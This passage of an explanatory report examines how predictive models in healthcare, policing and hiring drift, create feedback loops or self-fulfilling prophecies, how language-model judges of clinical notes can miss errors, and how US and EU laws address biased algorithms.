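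Checking only how well a model ranks people can miss drift in its predicted risks. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study that followed models of acute kidney injury for nine years. The models ranked patients as well as before, but their predicted risks drifted away from the actual rates. With a fixed cut-off, such a model can select too many people or too few, and the error may be larger in one group.

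Models hosted by a supplier can also change without any action by the user. Guan and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4, now an old model, gave different answers to 25.5% of questions from a radiology exam when researchers repeated them months later. Some of those changes may have been random variation between runs.

Regular retraining can hide a change in the label's meaning. In the two-group example, suppose a clinic that serves group B closes, and spending on the group falls from $700 to $500 per unit of need. A retrained model would still predict cost perfectly, so a check on accuracy would not detect the change. But people in B with a need of 10 would now score $5,000, below the $6,000 cut-off, and B would lose all 50 of its places. The monthly check on selection rates would detect this loss.

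### When a system creates its own evidence

Some systems learn from records that their own decisions produced. In a study of drug crime in Oakland, Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial policing tool, for every day of 2011. They assumed that police would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. As these extra records entered the data, the algorithm predicted that a growing share of crime would happen in the places it had already targeted.

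*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains this with a simple model. Each day, one officer visits one of two areas. The chance of visiting an area equals its share of the crimes recorded so far, and a crime enters the records only if the officer finds it.

If crime is equally common in both areas, each area's long-run share of visits depends on the original records and on luck. If the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, they eventually visit only the second, because visits there produce slightly more records, which lead to more visits.

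Reports from residents weaken the effect because they don't depend on where the officer goes. If reports get half the weight, the second area ends up with 53.6% of visits under Ensign and colleagues' formula, compared with the 52.4% that its share of the crime would justify.

One proposed correction is to discard a larger share of the crimes that police discover in the places they visit most. Suppose an officer spends 900 days in one area and 100 in another, and finds crime on 10% of days in both. The records would contain 90 crimes from the first area and 10 from the second. Keeping 10% of the first area's records and 90% of the second's leaves 9 from each, which matches the equal crime rates. In simulations with Oakland data, this brought each area's share of patrols close to its share of crime. But the correction assumes that police find crime, and residents report it, in proportion to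 how much there is, and it may fail otherwise.

A field trial gives some reassurance about one kind of predictive policing system. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used data from three Los Angeles police divisions, which chose at random each day whether to give officers a map from an algorithm or from a human analyst. The racial and ethnic mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between days with the algorithm's map and days with the analyst's. The algorithm predicted burglary and car crime from reported crimes, so arrests did not directly feed back into it.

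Two of these researchers had helped develop the algorithm. The comparison also can't show whether both maps were biased. It provides little evidence about long-term feedback because the maps alternated over a few months. The researchers warn that the result may not hold for systems that use arrests.

The direction of the bias can differ between cities. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate on average than the older method of sending officers to known hot spots, though both had feedback problems. But its bias grew faster, so it could become the worse of the two over a longer period. In some simulations, both methods sent too many officers to white neighbourhoods. An agency should therefore measure the bias in its own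 city, and record whether a patrol found each crime or a resident reported it.

### Accurate predictions that do harm

Predictions can also change the outcomes they predict. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer. The hospital uses a model to reserve treatment for those likely to live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

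In an invented example, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with radiotherapy and 58% without it. For fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with it and 20% without. Before the hospital used the model, everyone got radiotherapy, so survival was 60% and 40%. Afterwards, only patients with slow-growing tumours get it, and survival is 60% and 20%. If the two groups are the same size, the chance that the model ranks a survivor above someone who died rises from 60% to 71%, counting ties as half. The model looks better because 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die.

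A useful model can look less accurate when people act on its predictions and prevent the predicted outcome. In the earlier example, tutoring keeps some at-risk students from dropping out, so the predictions that they would drop out count as errors, and the resulting fall in accuracy is a good sign.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also consider a simple case in which the hospital previously treated everyone or no one. They prove that a model has not helped patients if it is calibrated both before and after launch, meaning that its predictions match the outcomes both times. Either doctors treat patients as they did before, or they have changed treatment only for patients for whom the change makes no difference.

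The danger is especially serious for groups that have had poor care. An accurate model predicts bad outcomes for them, so doctors may give scarce treatment to others, and the predicted outcomes then occur. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore want monitoring to focus on who gets treatment and how patients fare. They think the best way to find out whether a model is safe is a trial that randomly gives some clinicians access to it.

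### Testing whether predictions change outcomes

*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a test that an organisation can run before it trains a model. The organisation assigns "high risk" and "low risk" predictions at random, lets people act on them and compares the outcomes. Because the predictions are random, any difference beyond chance must come from people's reactions to them.

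If the outcome occurs in a share a₀ of people with one prediction and a₁ of people with the other, they estimate that the number needed for each prediction is:

N = 3.84 × [2(a₀ + a₁) − (a₀ + a₁)²] / [2(a₀ − a₁)²]

For rates of 40% and 30%, this gives about 175, which is too few for a reliable test. With that number, a typical result only just reaches significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the effect requires about 350 people for each prediction.

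Detecting small effects requires far larger samples. Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the method on data from a Japanese fashion site that had placed recommended items at random. In the full data, an item's position affected men's clicks (P = 0.014), but the method detected this effect in only 52% of samples of 100,000. The method can also miss effects that cancel out, such as when a prediction helps one group and harms another, so analysts should run it separately for each group.

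Giving doctors or judges random predictions about real people would usually be unethical. The test suits decisions where a wrong prediction does little harm, such as who gets a reminder. For serious decisions, comparing real predictions with none is safer, as the trials in Wisconsin and Colorado did.

### Language models as judges

Organisations increasingly use one language model to grade another's work, for example to check whether an AI-written medical note is complete. The grade is a new proxy label for a clinician's judgement, and it can be wrong more often for some patients than for others.

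*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that these judges miss important errors. In one study of eight judge designs, the judges were little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. In a study of advice on children's care, judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers that doctors had rated unsafe. Yet 13 of 49 healthcare studies that used such judges included no check by human experts.

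High agreement with clinicians doesn't show that a judge catches unsafe notes. If 5 of 100 notes are unsafe, a judge that misses all five and wrongly flags five others still agrees with the clinicians on 90% of the notes.

The judge's errors can also hide a gap between groups. Suppose the judge flags 2% of notes as unsafe in both groups, and every flag is correct. Clinicians then review a random sample of the notes it passed and find that the judge catches half of the unsafe notes in group A but only a quarter in group B. The true rates of unsafe notes are therefore 4% and 8%. Clinicians should do this review without seeing the judge's verdicts, and analysts should report the results for each group.

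Feedback effects arise again when a team uses the judge's grades to choose a prompt or train a model, because the system then learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly. Abou Mrad and colleagues found that one prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points according to one judge, but by only 13.1 according to a judge from another model family. The same prompt reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. They recommend that clinicians compare the old and new systems on cases not used in development.

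The judge can drift too. In an audit of three commercial note-writing tools, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore advise teams to fix the judge's model version and instructions before testing it, and to treat any update as a new judge. Having the judge regrade a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled can reveal a change in the judge, but it can't show whether the judge still works on today's patients, so clinicians also need to review new cases. A CUSUM chart of how often the clinicians disagree with the judge can help the team detect a change early. If the judge blocks unsafe notes, the team should test a replacement safeguard in advance, because switching the judge off would let those notes through.

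## What laws and institutions require

Most of the checks described so far are voluntary, but several laws address biased algorithms. A useful test of each law is whether obeying it would have exposed the fault in the 2019 hospital score, which ranked patients by predicted cost although the programme was meant to select them by need. Legislators and regulators delayed, narrowed or rewrote several of these laws in 2025 and 2026. The table shows where they stood on December 5, 2026.

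| Rule | Status | Would compliance have exposed the use of cost for need? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 72 | High-risk rules start on December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 | Possibly, depending on how developers must describe their data |
| New York City's hiring audit law | Enforced since July 2023 | No |
| US transparency rule for clinical software | Ends on December 28, 2026 | Possibly, if a reader compared two entries |
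| US health non-discrimination rule (Section 1557) | Duties on decision tools since May 2025 | Probably not |
| Colorado's AI law | First version repealed in May 2026, replacement due on January 1, 2027 | Probably not |
| Disparate impact law | People can still sue over jobs, but federal agencies have retreated | Only if someone measured need |

### Audits of selection rates

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. An independent auditor must check each tool every year, and the employer must publish a summary. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex and racial group, then divides it by the rate of the group selected most often to get an *impact ratio*. The law sets no pass mark, but US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

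The law doesn't cover hospitals, but in the 2019 study the same calculation might have led an auditor to suspect bias against white patients, when the bias was against Black patients. Black patients qualified automatically at about 1.6 times the rate of white patients, so the impact ratio would have been 1 for Black patients and about 0.63 for white patients.

In the earlier example with groups A and B, the impact ratio for B is 5%/30%, or 0.17. A ratio that low would be a warning sign, but without data on need, it can't show whether the target is bad or people in B are healthier.

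Few employers seem to publish these audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. That doesn't prove the rest broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools are covered. Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

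### Rules about training data

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" AI systems. Most of the rules for them were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment came into force on July 27, 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for systems on the act's list of sensitive uses and August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products. The list includes emergency triage and public authorities' decisions about access to healthcare. The rules might not cover a private hospital's list of patients for extra nursing.

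Article 10 requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The data behind the 2019 score could have met most of that standard, since the bills were real and came from both Black and white patients. The fault lay in what the data recorded about those patients, which the requirement for representativeness does not address because it concerns who is in the data.

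Article 10 also requires developers to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. The second duty could have helped if the developer had written that the data measured health need, because an assessor could have tested that claim against blood pressure readings. A statement that the data measured medical spending would have been true, and might not have led to any further checks.

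The act doesn't specify which description is good enough. Ceccon and colleagues complain that it leaves the practical work of detecting bias "completely undefined". Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail, and developers who follow them are presumed to comply with the law. But Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

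Ceccon and colleagues propose a "Data Bias Profile", a set of measures that are easy to calculate because they need no outside information. The profile could help developers spot input proxies, but developers can't tell from cost data alone that cost is the wrong label.

Article 72 requires developers to collect data on a system's performance throughout its life and check that it still meets the act's requirements. If they define performance as accuracy in predicting cost, a score like the one in the 2019 study could pass every year.

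### Telling hospitals what a tool predicts

Since January 2025, an American rule has required makers of certified health record software to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply. *Decision support interventions* (2024), a guide from ONC, the federal office that certifies the software, lists these facts, which include the value the tool produces and the tool's intended use. For the 2019 score, those two entries might have been "total medical spending next year" and "finding patients with complex health needs", and a careful reader could have noticed the mismatch.

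The other entries would have helped less. Developers had to report on fairness in their test data, but this developer could truthfully have reported that costs were almost the same for Black and white patients with equal scores. Developers could also mark some of the most useful information as unavailable, including tests on outside data and evidence of effects on patients. They had to fill in the entries only for tools that came with their own software. For a score bought from another company, the software only needed a place for hospitals to record the information.

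In October 2026, ONC finalised a rule called HTI-5 that, from December 28, removes these requirements and a duty to manage the tools' risks. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC reasoned that clinicians rarely opened the descriptions, that the burden discouraged investment, and that other federal rules already deal with the safety of algorithms. ONC also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness when it proposed the change, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026) reports that ONC scrapped 14 of its 60 certification criteria, not the 34 it had planned, but ONC still went ahead with this change.

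Most commenters on the proposal opposed removing the descriptions. Some pointed out that the main readers are the hospital staff who buy and oversee software. This is a good answer to ONC's first reason, because one person can catch a bad target by reading two lines before the hospital signs the contract, even if doctors never open the page.

### Non-discrimination rules and Colorado's rewrite

Many decision tools fall outside medical device regulation. Nonalgorithmic notes that, for these tools, the main remaining federal protection will be the non-discrimination rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which applies to health programmes that receive federal money. Since May 2025, these programmes have had to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from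 those tools.

The 2019 score used age and sex, so a hospital would have had to put it on the list. But the score didn't use race, so staff reviewing its inputs would have had little reason to compare Black and white patients. The rule also bans discrimination through tools that don't use race, so a regulator could act once someone had found the gap. It doesn't require hospitals to look for the gap by measuring illness.

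Colorado's 2024 AI law would have gone further by requiring companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess the impact of high-risk systems every year. An assessor might then have asked what a system's score was for. The state repealed the law on May 14, 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the replacement drops both duties but still requires companies to keep records and tell people about automated decisions. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

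The new law gives people who receive an adverse decision a right to correct inaccurate personal information and, in some cases, to have a human reconsider the decision. Neither right helps much when a tool is designed to predict the wrong outcome. A patient could check every bill behind her score and find no mistakes, yet have no way of knowing that white patients with the same score were healthier. The campaign group EPIC says that many of the organisations most likely to use such tools are exempt, and that only the attorney general can enforce the law.

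### Does the proxy match the requirement?

The older US doctrine of *disparate impact* fits the problem better because it can make a practice illegal even if nobody intended to discriminate. In an employment case, the worker first shows that the practice disadvantages a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if the employer succeeds, the worker can win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would have served the same purpose.

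In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the US Supreme Court considered Alabama's rule that prison guards must be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds. Those limits would have excluded about 41% of American women and less than 1% of men. The state said that guards needed to be strong, so strength was the ideal target, and height and weight were proxies for it. But the state offered no evidence linking these proxies to the strength the job required. The Court replied that if strength was the real requirement, Alabama could test it directly.

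Bartlett, Morse, Wallace and Stanton (2021) turned this reasoning into a statistical test in *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability Under the Civil Rights Acts*. An analyst fits a line that predicts the proxy from the legitimate requirement:

Proxy = a + b × requirement + u

The remainder, u, is the part of the proxy that the requirement doesn't explain. If u is related to group membership, the proxy fails. Women are shorter than men of equal strength, so height would fail as a proxy for strength.

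The test was designed for a model's inputs, but it works on labels too. In the two-group example, the line that best predicts cost from need rises $850 per unit of need. On average, people in A cost $630 more than the line predicts and people in B cost $630 less, so cost fails the test even though its correlation with need is 0.94.

The test is difficult to run because it requires a measure of need, which somebody has to collect, if only for a sample of people. A plaintiff challenging the 2019 score in court would have faced the same difficulty at the first step, because Black patients were over-represented among those selected and the disadvantage appeared only when equally ill patients were compared. The last step would have been easier, because the study's comparison of labels provided an alternative that nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group.

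Federal agencies have largely stopped bringing disparate impact cases. An executive order in April 2025 directed them to give these cases low priority, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its rules on equal access to credit. Workers can still sue their employers for disparate impact because Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991.

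### How much testing hospitals do

Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested for bias, so fewer than a third of all hospitals had tested for bias locally. Hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely to test.

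Even these figures may overstate how well hospitals check for label bias. A hospital that compared predicted with actual costs in each group could truthfully report that it had tested for bias, but the 2019 score would have passed that test.

Outside checks can find problems quickly. Medicare is piloting AI tools that help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Within three months, the agency in charge had sent compliance demands to four of its six suppliers, according to records that Nonalgorithmic describes. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. This means clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. These may not all be errors, because the AI may have referred some requests to clinicians rather than rejected them. The figure can be calculated only because the agency kept both sets of decisions.

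### Contracts and outside verification

With the federal rule ending, Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to demand the 31 facts in their purchase contracts, and again with every update. Runquist offers model contract clauses and an equity checklist to use before buying. A hospital that wants to catch label bias should also have the contract state plainly which variable the model predicts and give the hospital the right to compare scores with outcomes it chooses.

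Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) argue in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that an audit can certify an unequal policy if it begins after an organisation has chosen its objective. They want auditors to start earlier, identify who chose the objective and what alternatives they considered, name the proxies, and explain why those proxies represent the underlying goal. They also want public bodies' contracts to guarantee access to change logs, incident reports and independent testing. Of the proposals here, this one deals most directly with the choice of target. But a developer can always write a plausible explanation, so the auditor should also ask for data.

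The Federation of American Scientists' *FairCare Verification* (2026) addresses Medicaid, the insurance that most states pay private companies to run. Some of those companies use algorithms to approve treatment or rank patients by risk. The proposal would add community impact statements and nurse-led audits. It points out that civil rights enforcement relies mainly on individual complaints, although a single patient can rarely detect a statistical pattern.

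Nurses might well notice very ill patients with low scores. But the doctors in the 2019 study corrected little of the bias, so auditors would need data on whole groups as well as individual cases. The proposal, published in June, also relied partly on ONC's certification standards to bring in its reforms, but ONC cut those standards back four months later. State contracts with the companies look more dependable.

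### The case against heavier duties

The main objection is cost. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a European Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the EU demands too much of such systems and that the postponement only delayed the problem. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that technology companies warned Colorado's original law would drive businesses away. ONC estimated that its proposed cuts would save software developers 1.4 million hours in the first year, about 4,000 hours each, but that figure covers the whole package and doesn't isolate the time spent on descriptions of predictive tools.

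These are reasonable objections to long assessments that nobody reads. They are much weaker against a duty to state what a model predicts and what the decision is for. A developer already knows both and could write them down in an afternoon. Testing whether the two match takes more work, but a supplier can do it once for many customers. The maker of the 2019 score repeated the researchers' analysis on 3.7 million patients.

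Audits are harder for small clinics, which often have no data analysts and too few patients in some groups to detect a gap. If the law made each of them run a full audit, some would produce meaningless results and others would give up useful tools. Runquist proposes a tiered approach for small hospitals and those that mainly serve poor patients. Pooling data between clinics, with the supplier paying for the analysis, would also help.

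Organisations also worry about collecting data on race. European law gives such data special protection, and US lenders generally may not ask for it outside mortgages. An employer that measures a racial gap may create evidence for a lawsuit against itself, and may face a different lawsuit if it acts on the gap. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had scored well enough.

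Lawmakers can remove some of this risk. The Digital Omnibus widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). US legislators could protect organisations that test their systems and fix any bias they find. Changing what a system predicts is also easier to defend than discarding its results, especially if the change is made before anyone has been selected. A hospital that replaces predicted cost with predicted illness needs data on race to check the effect, but it applies the same rule to every patient and doesn't use anyone's race to decide who gets a place.
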